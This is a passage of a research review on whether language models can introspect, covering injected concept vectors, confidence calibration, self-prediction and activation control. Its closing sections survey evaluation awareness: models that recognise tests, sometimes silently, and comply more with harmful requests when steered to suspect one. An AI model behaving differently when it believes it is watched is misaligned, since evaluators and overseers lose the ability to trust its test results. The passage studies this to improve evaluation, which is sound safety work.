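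These results count against a simple yes-bias, though the direction d still explains a good deal. They don't by themselves exclude the threshold rule, which responds to the length of an activation vector. A vector and its opposite have the same length, so the rule could respond to both. Lindsey's injections of random vectors into Opus 4.1 are better evidence against it. The model noticed none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 in 100, whereas concept vectors worked at strength 2. Whatever Opus detects, it is more sensitive to meaningful directions than to length alone.

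### Where the ability comes from

No developer is known to have trained these models on injected vectors, so the detector probably developed for some other purpose. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which it appears. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, false positives were still common after supervised fine-tuning. They fell to nearly zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

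The researchers then repeated this stage with several variations and measured the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The result was +14.4 percentage points with ordinary preference training, −13.5 with training on only the preferred replies, and +0.6 when they shuffled which reply was preferred. Contrasting good replies with bad ones was therefore essential. Training on any one of the data's domains produced some of the effect, so no particular subject was required. Nobody has explained why learning to prefer one answer about programming, for example, should help a model detect a vector in its activations.

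Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model said yes more often, but it also became better at telling trials with an injection from those without, with balanced accuracy rising from about 55% to 78%. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in controls, and later layers suppressed it. The models may still not have been close to answering yes, because the ratio in controls could have been very small.

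Researchers can also train models to detect injections. Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives, according to Singh and colleagues, who object that such training may install a special-purpose detector instead of revealing a general capacity. A high score doesn't rule out that possibility.

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they added to the model's activations in every trial, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Detection of injected concepts that they hadn't used in training rose by 75 percentage points, with no increase in false positives. Because the vector was the same in every trial, it contained no information about whether a concept had been injected. The rest of the network must already have contained that information, and the added vector made the model report it.

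### Changes that models do not report

The detector seems to need something to compare the altered state with. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers overwrote a model's representation of what the user had asked instead of adding an unrelated concept. The models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, did not detect the change and confidently misreported the request in their written reasoning. The researchers suggest that an added concept stands out against the rest of the input, whereas overwriting the input leaves no clean version for comparison. Larger models may do better, but the explanation fits Lindsey's suggestion that models register whether their activations agree with the context.

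If this is right, the models detect inconsistency and miss internal changes that are consistent with everything else. That would seriously limit the use of self-reports to find out whether a model had been tampered with, because someone who altered a model's beliefs thoroughly enough would also remove the inconsistencies the model needs to notice the change.

Models may also fail to report a state that strongly influences them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states associated with pain into a model. The states changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could still read them from the activations where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could even name the state without error. Without such training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

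The pain experiment shows that a model can carry information without reporting it. The model may still be able to report it, because developers often train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that training could suppress reports of pain just as it seems to suppress reports of injected thoughts. A natural next step would be to repeat the experiment with the refusal direction removed.

### An experiment to separate the two readings

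Asking models to identify the source of a disturbance can't settle the dispute, since a model might detect a disturbance without being able to identify its source. Varying the injection and its fit with the text separately would be more useful. An experimenter could inject "bread" while a model processes a text about baking, then while it processes one about tax law. For comparison, other prompts would mention bread in each setting without an injection. If the model detects only clashes, it should report a disturbance in both tax-law versions and neither baking version. If it detects injections, it should report a disturbance in both injected versions, whatever the text is about.

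A model that reports only clashes might still be monitoring itself, because it could be useful for the model to represent a clash in its own processing. The second part of the experiment would test what the model uses this signal for. The researchers would give the model long calculations without ever mentioning thoughts or injections. On some trials, they would disrupt the calculation internally by adding noise or switching off components. On others, they would add an irrelevant, bizarre paragraph to the prompt, chosen so that it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

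If the circuit found by Macar and colleagues monitors processing, it should respond to the internal disruptions even though they involve no concept vector. The model should then check its work or warn about errors more often, mainly on trials where it is likely to be wrong. It shouldn't do so for the bizarre paragraph. Holding the gate features at their normal level should remove the extra checking, even though the calculation is still disrupted. If the circuit only changes how the model answers questions about injected thoughts, holding the gates fixed shouldn't affect the checking or the warnings.

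## What confidence, self-prediction and control of internal states show

Planted sentences, prefills and injected vectors are rare outside experiments. In ordinary work, a model has other things to monitor, such as whether its answer is right and what it is about to write. Researchers can test this monitoring by asking ordinary questions and comparing the model's judgement of itself with what it then does. But the wording of a question often reveals how hard it is, so a model may judge itself well without using any information about its internal state.

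### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Its metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence every time and gets 90% of its answers right. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse, a participant who has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration because they report 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one.

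Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and marks each answer as confident or not.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Not confident | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The model is confident on 50/60, or 83%, of its right answers and on 20/40, or 50%, of its wrong ones. The gap between these rates reflects its sensitivity, which is 0.67 when measured by AUROC. Calibration depends on the percentages the model reports for its two confidence levels. It is right on 71% of its confident answers and 33% of the others, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported those percentages. If it reported 95% and 80% instead, it would be badly overconfident, but its sensitivity would be the same. Real models often combine moderate sensitivity with overconfidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language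 Models*, report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, with confidence well above its accuracy.

Now suppose that 70 of the 100 questions ask for capital cities, of which the model gets 50 right, and 30 ask when minor painters were born, of which it gets 10 right. A classifier that reads only the questions and marks every capital-city question as "confident" produces the same table, and so has the same sensitivity, without any access to the model. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show privileged access, because the model may be using the same rule. Better evidence would be confidence that separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones among the capital-city questions.

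### Allowing for how good the model is at the task

A model that is better at a task usually has more evidence to base its confidence on. Its sensitivity may therefore be higher than another model's only because its answers are better. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which they designed for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Performance on the task itself is

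d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that answers "positive" to 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind each answer, would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio compares the two:

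M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, the M-ratio is 1.4/2 = 0.7, and the model's confidence doesn't reflect all of the evidence behind its answers.

Servajean and Servajean measured this in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". Each model made 10,000 or 20,000 judgements per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings were useful but not ideal. The correction changed how GPT-5 and DeepSeek compared across tasks, since their AUROCs differed largely in line with how good they were at each task, while their M-ratios did not differ significantly.

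Servajean and Servajean also tested control by telling the models that one of the two answers would be risky if wrong. This should move the decision criterion,

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate))

The model in the film-review example starts with a criterion of 0. If wrongly answering "negative" becomes the worse mistake, it might answer "positive" to 93% of positive reviews and 31% of negative ones. Its criterion would move to about −0.5, but its d′ would still be about 2. GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction on all three tasks, to below −0.6 or above 0.6 depending on which answer was risky. The other models' criteria usually moved too. Changing answers at random would have made the models worse at telling the two kinds of sentence apart, but d′ didn't drop significantly in most comparisons. The models therefore seem to have changed mainly their doubtful answers.

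That is a useful form of control, but the sentences that produce low confidence are often ones that any reader would find ambiguous. Even an M-ratio of 1 wouldn't show that a model had information an outsider lacked. Servajean and Servajean don't claim that the models monitor themselves.

Nor does the M-ratio work for open-ended questions, which have no pair of possible answers from which to calculate d′. Cacioli had used it on them by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. That derives d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, so their ratio comes out near 1 however good the confidence is. He later withdrew those results and instead used the share of uncertainty that confidence removes:

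I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example with 100 questions, the share of uncertainty removed is about 9%. For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it was between 15% and 30% on one set of trivia questions. Cacioli calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not from anything the models reported.

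In a further revision in July 2026, Cacioli corrected a scoring program that had missed 53% of one model's right answers, mostly because they were inside longer sentences. He had reported that the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. After the correction, the rank correlation between the two was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0 on the other. With four models, a correlation of 0.80 or stronger in either direction occurs by chance one time in three.

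Liu and colleagues cite the withdrawn M-ratio results in their survey, including the suggestion that post-training makes confidence less efficient on scientific questions. They also report M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence taken from token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for confidence stated in words. Some of that gap may be real, because stated confidence is coarse. In one study that used a scale from 0 to 100, over 75% of the replies used the same three values. But the token-probability figures come from short factual questions, and if these were open-ended, values near 1 mean very little.

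### Models and people

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' answer probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well if the options were in the right format. Later results are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' survey, some models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's did on tasks such as predicting American football results, though these experiments often had fewer than 50 questions. Unlike people, models struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done. Models could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete, but their predictions didn't improve with practice, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. In one set of digit-manipulation tasks, long written reasoning improved the models' answers but made the models worse at judging them.

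Steyvers and Peters note that people and models may arrive at confidence in similar ways. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, and one theory holds that people do something like this in their heads. But psychologists usually think human confidence depends on a second-order representation of the state that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters suspect that language models may not form one unless a prompt asks for it.

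Confidence taken from a model's token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the model states. Post-training may be part of the reason, since the people who rate replies tend to prefer ones that don't express doubt. When a model doesn't warn users that it is guessing, it may therefore lack a signal of uncertainty, or training may have taught it not to mention one.

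### Tests that don't ask for a report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without relying on their stated confidence, by adapting experiments in which a monkey can decline a test. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose earlier results the model has seen. If the model can tell what it knows, it should give the teammate the questions that it got wrong in a separate test.

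It could also pass on questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of such cues. Let x be whether the model answers a question itself, y whether it got that question right before, and z how easy the question looks. Then

r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If x and y have a correlation of 0.4, and z has correlations of 0.5 with x and 0.6 with y, the partial correlation between x and y after controlling for z is only 0.14. Ackerman's cues included topic, length, human ratings of difficulty and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

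Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on every set. Ackerman also measured confidence by how widely a model had spread its probabilities over the multiple-choice options, because whether it had been right is a crude measure. This gave partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The cues often predicted the choice to delegate at least as well, and some models used them wrongly. Several, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets.

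This is some of the better evidence that models use an internal signal of confidence in a decision. It doesn't fully answer the objection about a classifier that reads only the questions, because a trained classifier might find many more cues than Ackerman thought to remove. He accepts that some cues may remain.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model is given a question from the earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong, and must choose another without seeing its first answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it answered and avoid it. To measure how often the model changes its answer anyway, he also ran a version that told it only that its answer had been "lost in transmission".

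Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong. They could have done this without avoiding their first answer, by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. A model that picked at random should do no better than chance on questions it first got wrong, while one that avoids its first answer should tend to choose its second preference. On both sets of multiple-choice questions that Ackerman analysed this way, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini gave results that none of the three alternative strategies could explain. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

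### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models directly to predict their own replies. A model gets a hypothetical prompt, such as the start of a sentence about 1931, and has to name the second character of the reply it would give. It has to answer immediately, without writing the reply first. If it would reply "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct answer is "i".

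Before training on their own behaviour, models predicted it about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is more capable and had been trained on the same facts about Llama. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, even though nobody had told the model what its new behaviour was. The method failed for longer outputs, such as stories.

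*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does without introspecting, because the two models differ. According to Lindsey, the study found that a model predicts other models better the more similar they are to it, and each model is most similar to itself. Models in the study had no advantage at predicting themselves beyond the effect of this similarity.

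Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing "Kingdom" internally, as it would if it were really replying, and then picking out the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model information that outsiders lack, but they deny that it requires the model to represent its own processing. A person can similarly predict whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, without needing insight into her sense of humour. A prediction made this way would still be useful to users because it would tell them how the model would behave, even if it didn't explain why.

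An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing whether models can report why they choose as they do. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to make choices using random weights for different attributes, such as caring four times as much about a flat's light as about its price. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from the question, and imagining a single choice wouldn't reveal them either.

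But the training that gave the models these preferences may also have stored a description of them. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may come from this description and not from monitoring a decision as it happens, just as a person may know that she is stingy without noticing it while she shops. Researchers could test this by temporarily changing a model's activations so that it weighs price differently. If its reports came from a stored description, they would stay the same even when its choices changed.

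Naphade and colleagues tested self-prediction in models that had no special training for it. In the four tasks of their Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word of its reply, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning, identifies which of five versions of a question produced one of its replies, or writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). The objection about similarity applies here too, most obviously to the clues, since two copies of a network make the same associations. The clue task also hardly distinguished the models, because nearly all scored above 90%.

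The ethical dilemmas gave the most striking result. GPT-5.2's prediction, made without reasoning, was closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models definitely have access to their long-term behaviour. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose a model chooses option A 60% of the time after reasoning, but 95% of the time when it answers immediately. The divergence between the two is 0.56. A prediction of 70% would reduce it to 0.02, but so would a prediction of 50%, which requires no self-knowledge. The researchers had selected dilemmas on which other models disagreed, so a model could have improved its score merely by becoming less certain when asked to predict itself.

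### Labels taken from a model's own activations

In all these tests, the model judges its answers or behaviour. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether a model has access to its activations. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live reading of their brain activity and learns to change it.

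1. The researchers give the model a sentence, such as one about treating somebody kindly or cruelly, and average its activations over the sentence to get a vector h̄.
2. They choose a direction w and calculate the score w·h̄.
3. They label the sentence 1 if the score is high and 0 if it is low.
4. They show the model a series of sentences with their labels and ask it to label a new one.

Without being told what the labels meant, the models learned to predict them, and did better with more examples. They did best when w was the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and generally better on directions that accounted for more of the variation in the activations. They fell short of an ideal observer on every kind of direction. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, which they call a "metacognitive space".

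The weakness is that a sentence's activations depend on its content. If most of the sentences with label 1 describe kindness, a model can learn to label kindness without monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the labels from the vectors that enter the network's first layer. For directions chosen by how much activations vary along them, the probes did at least as well as the model.

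For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting w, so that it no longer corresponded to anything meaningful. The scores still came from the model's activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. This is stronger evidence against privileged access than the first result, which shows only that the model didn't need it. Still, a shuffled direction may account for little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do badly on such directions.

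In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts contradicted something the model knew, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France, and labels recorded how strongly "Paris" or "Rome" dominated inside the network. Models could often predict these labels from examples. Singh and colleagues gave probes only the initial vectors for the two names, and the probes were right 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. The probes had up to 450 examples to learn from and the models had 30, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that much of the label can be predicted from the names alone.

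The original study also changed the internal state directly, and the models' answers shifted. This establishes a causal link between the state and the answers, which the label-prediction results do not. It may not show that the models monitor the state, because any answer computed from that state would shift too.

### Changing activations on purpose

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control the score, by writing a new sentence that matched label 1 or label 0. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

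d = (mean score for label 1 − mean score for label 0) / standard deviation

The models moved the score the right way, most strongly along the moral direction, but their control was imprecise. When a direction accounted for much of the variation, prompts that targeted it usually moved the score along it less than prompts that targeted something else. Singh and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a model that writes about a kind act will raise a score that goes with kindness. In another version, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model could change only how it processed that sentence. Lindsey points out that even this change may be a by-product of preparing to write text like the examples.

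*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three explanations for why a score might move as instructed. The model may choose sentences using what the conversation reveals about which ones score well, choose them using access to its own activations, or change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. Having a different model write the sentences rules out the second explanation. When Aoki and colleagues required privileged access to the quantity being controlled, four open models showed significant control in only some of the settings tested.

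Lindsey ran a simpler experiment. He told Claude models to write a particular sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while they wrote it. He then compared the activations h on the sentence with the concept vector v for aquariums:

similarity = (h·v) / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖)

All the models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. When Lindsey told them not to think about it, they represented it less strongly, but usually still more strongly than unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none, so having read the word doesn't fully explain the effect.

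The result shows that an instruction can change a model's internal state while the text it writes stays the same. It doesn't show that the model monitors that state, and Lindsey says that the ability may not require introspection. To test whether it does, a researcher could weaken the "aquariums" representation halfway through the sentence, without changing the text, and see whether the model restores it.

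The less capable Claude models usually showed a larger gap between "think" and "don't think" than the more capable ones, so this ability doesn't simply increase with general ability. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still active in the final layer, where it could affect the next token. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the level of unrelated words by that layer, so the finished sentence would have shown no trace of it.

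## Does noticing a test change what the model does?

Metacognition includes control as well as monitoring, so it matters whether models use what they notice. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums, the instruction specified what should change. A model that suspects a test gets no such instruction, so any change in its behavior has to come from the suspicion.

A model's activations may distinguish tests from real use without the model saying so. A model may also say that it suspects a test and then answer as usual. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines evaluation awareness as recognising an evaluation and altering one's behaviour as a result. By that definition, a model that recognised every test but never changed its behaviour as a result would have no evaluation awareness, even if it scored perfectly on *EvalDetectBench*. It is clearer to measure separately whether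 the model's activations distinguish tests from real use, whether it says it suspects a test, and whether its behaviour changes.

### What models register and what they say

Heidari and colleagues compared the internal distinction with the statement in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used the probe to separate real users' messages from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. In every model, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. MASK prompts also differ from chats in topic and style, so surface features may explain part of the probe's success.

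The models rarely mentioned tests. In 3,000 replies per model to MASK prompts, the share showing any sign of test awareness ranged from 0.17% to 6.1%. The probe's scores hardly predicted which prompts would produce those replies, with correlations below 0.19 in every layer. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the two measures track different signals.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because rare remarks keep the correlation low whatever the probe detects. If p is the share of replies that show awareness, then approximately

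correlation = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12p(1 − p))

where the AUROC is for predicting which replies show it. In Qwen3-32B, p was 5.3%, so even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation of only 0.39. The observed 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.26 if the relation was reversed, since the paper gives only the size of the correlation. A better reason for doubt is that the best random direction reached 0.134 in the same model, and in four of the six models random directions did better than the probe.

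Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations of four models towards "evaluation" while the models wrote. On the 0-to-3 scale for signs of awareness, the average score rose by up to about 1.5 points in one model, 0.7 in another and 0.2 in a third. The fourth responded irregularly and sometimes wrote nothing. This shows that the direction can affect what models say, but a vector built from prompts about evaluators may just make them talk about evaluators, as an "ocean" vector makes them talk about the sea. The experiment also doesn't show whether steering changed the models' conduct. The researchers used MASK's prompts but not its honesty scoring, so we don't know whether the steered models became more honest.

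Even the measured rate of stated awareness depends on the judge's instructions. When Heidari and colleagues had the same judge model rescore the replies on a scale from 0 to 100 with looser instructions, the share of positive scores in the post-trained Olmo3 models rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. Under the looser instructions, the judge gave near-maximum scores to reasoning about how to play an assigned role. Of 80 replies that scored high under the looser instructions and 0 under the stricter ones, only four explicitly mentioned evaluation.

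### How often models mention tests

Reports from developers and outside testers suggest that models voiced awareness of being tested more often during 2025. Hobbhahn (2025) works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a model from an experimental run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the rate in behavioural audits at 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness so often that the results would have been unreliable.

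The figures vary too much between tasks to rank models by them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on a measure of evaluation awareness used by Neo Research, the highest of any model tested. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found stated awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models on tasks that hinted at which answer somebody preferred. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates on tasks where models could exploit loopholes, and suggests that models are sometimes aware without revealing it in their reasoning. According to the LessWrong post, Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, acted on such awareness without showing it in its reasoning.

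Longer reinforcement learning may be one cause of the rise. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) discusses a comparison by Aranguri and Bloom of two versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The versions share a base model and training data and differ only in how long the reinforcement learning lasted. Heidari and colleagues report that the extra training roughly doubled the rate of stated awareness. This comparison is more informative than one between Claude models, whose training may differ in many ways.

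### Asking a model to look out for tests

A prompt's wording can create much of the test awareness that researchers count. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios where an AI agent has a chance to act against its operators. Most of the models almost never mentioned a test. The capable models that did show awareness stopped doing so when the researchers removed metacognitive instructions from the prompt.

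An instruction such as "say if this looks like a test" changes how strongly a remark about testing suggests that the conversation is a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the instruction mentions testing in 5% of tests and 0.5% of real conversations. A remark then multiplies the odds that the conversation is a test by 10. If the instruction raises the two rates to 60% and 30%, a remark only doubles the odds. But silence becomes stronger evidence that the conversation is real. It multiplies the odds of a test by 0.57 (40/70) with the instruction, compared with 0.95 (95/99.5) without it.

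If a model is told to say when it suspects a test, its remark can show that it is able to distinguish a test from real use, but not that it would have raised the subject, or that the suspicion would have affected its decision, if nobody had mentioned tests. The instruction may also change the behavior that researchers want to measure, because once a model has written "this may be a test", the rest of its answer depends partly on those words. The published part of the pizza prompt contains no such instruction, so Opus's remark is better evidence that it tends to raise the possibility unprompted.

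### Changing the suspicion to see what happens

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave three open reasoning models harmful requests without telling them to look for tests. The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 12% to 23% of their replies. In the examples used to train the researchers' probe, QwQ-32B carried out 16.4% of the requests when it had voiced suspicion and 38.8% when it hadn't. An outrageous request invites both suspicion and refusal, so the two would go together even if neither affected the other, and the difference doesn't show that suspicion makes QwQ behave better.

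To find out whether suspicion affects what a model does, Abdelnabi and Salem modified each network so that it reasoned about tests more or less often. One change raised QwQ's rate of stated suspicion from 17.7% to 57.9%, and the other lowered it to 0.8%. They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful requests to carry out with a software tool, such as forging a transcript. One request in each pair named a real organisation, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model used the tool as asked.

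| Model | Organisation | Unmodified | Less suspicion | More suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Increasing suspicion made QwQ and Distill-Qwen comply with harmful requests more often, the opposite of what QwQ's unmodified replies suggested. The models may have treated a test as having no consequences, or as an exercise in following instructions. Reducing suspicion made Qwen3 comply about twice as often, which Abdelnabi and Salem take as a sign that test awareness had been restraining it. But increasing suspicion didn't make Qwen3 safer. The modifications that reduced suspicion could also be up to five times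 stronger than those that increased it, and the main results include no comparison with modifications in random directions. The stronger change may simply have weakened Qwen3's safety training.

The effect also depended on how the researchers measured behavior. When a judge model assessed whether written answers to other harmful requests complied, the modifications made no significant difference. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the judge missed partial compliance, whereas tool use is easy to count.

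Nayan and colleagues did compare their intervention with random directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 harmful requests while steering it towards "evaluation" or "deployment". Steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer by up to 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by up to 7.5. Random directions had no such effect, so here too, a stronger representation of being tested made a model less safe.

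By contrast, several studies of other models suggest that noticing a test does change behaviour. Hobbhahn describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model. Researchers suppressed internal features that had become more active during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. Sonnet then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Heidari and colleagues report that, in work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness of being tested raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on FORTRESS, a set of safety-related prompts.

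Researchers can also train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who did this and could then adjust the model's activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Their work shows that a network can connect recognition to behaviour and that researchers can interrupt the connection. Because they created the connection themselves, their work doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary training.

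By contrast, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that stated awareness of being tested has only a limited effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models. According to Heidari and colleagues, Knecht's team compared models' own replies with and without such statements, and also inserted the statements into models' reasoning to test their effect.

### Why the findings disagree

Both findings can be right, because Knecht and colleagues manipulated what a model says, whereas the steering experiments changed its internal representation. If a model already represents a conversation as a test, writing "this may be a test" adds little. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) that fits this explanation. Fine-tuning models on documents about how researchers design tests made them score as safer on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned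 being tested.

Inserting a sentence about tests into a model's reasoning might also change its answer partly by adding text, regardless of the sentence's meaning. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and found that having it reason before it answered hid most of the damage. Replacing that reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide roughly half as much, although that estimate is uncertain. Researchers therefore need to insert an equally long sentence on another subject for comparison.

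The effect also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguished remarks about ability in Qwen3-32B's reasoning on FORTRESS, such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions", from remarks about boundaries, such as "the user is testing my boundaries". Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with remarks about ability. An intervention that increases both kinds of remark could raise compliance in one model, lower it in another and leave the average unchanged in a third. This may explain why QwQ and Sonnet 4.5 moved in opposite directions, though the tasks also differed. Forging a transcript for a made-up university looks harmless to a model that thinks the request is an exercise, while an agent that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest.

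Nayan and colleagues told models about their situation instead of letting them notice it. They added short notes to harmful requests and tested 35 models. Average compliance was 18.0% without a note, 12.2% with a note saying the situation was real, and 13.2% with one saying a grader would assess the answer. These two notes make contradictory claims about the conversation but had nearly the same effect, so models may have treated both as a sign that the answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average, although it raised one small model's compliance by 30 points.

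In the same study, the models that were best at recognising tests from transcripts changed their answers the least when the researchers reworded a harmful request in these ways. The correlation was −0.79, and −0.77 after allowing for model size. If recognising tests were the main cause of the changes, we would expect the best detectors to change their answers the most. This was the only significant correlation of the 15 that Nayan and colleagues calculated between different measures of evaluation awareness. A model's score on one measure is therefore a poor guide to its scores on the others, and studying whether models detect tests can't replace studying how they behave.

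### The thermostat objection

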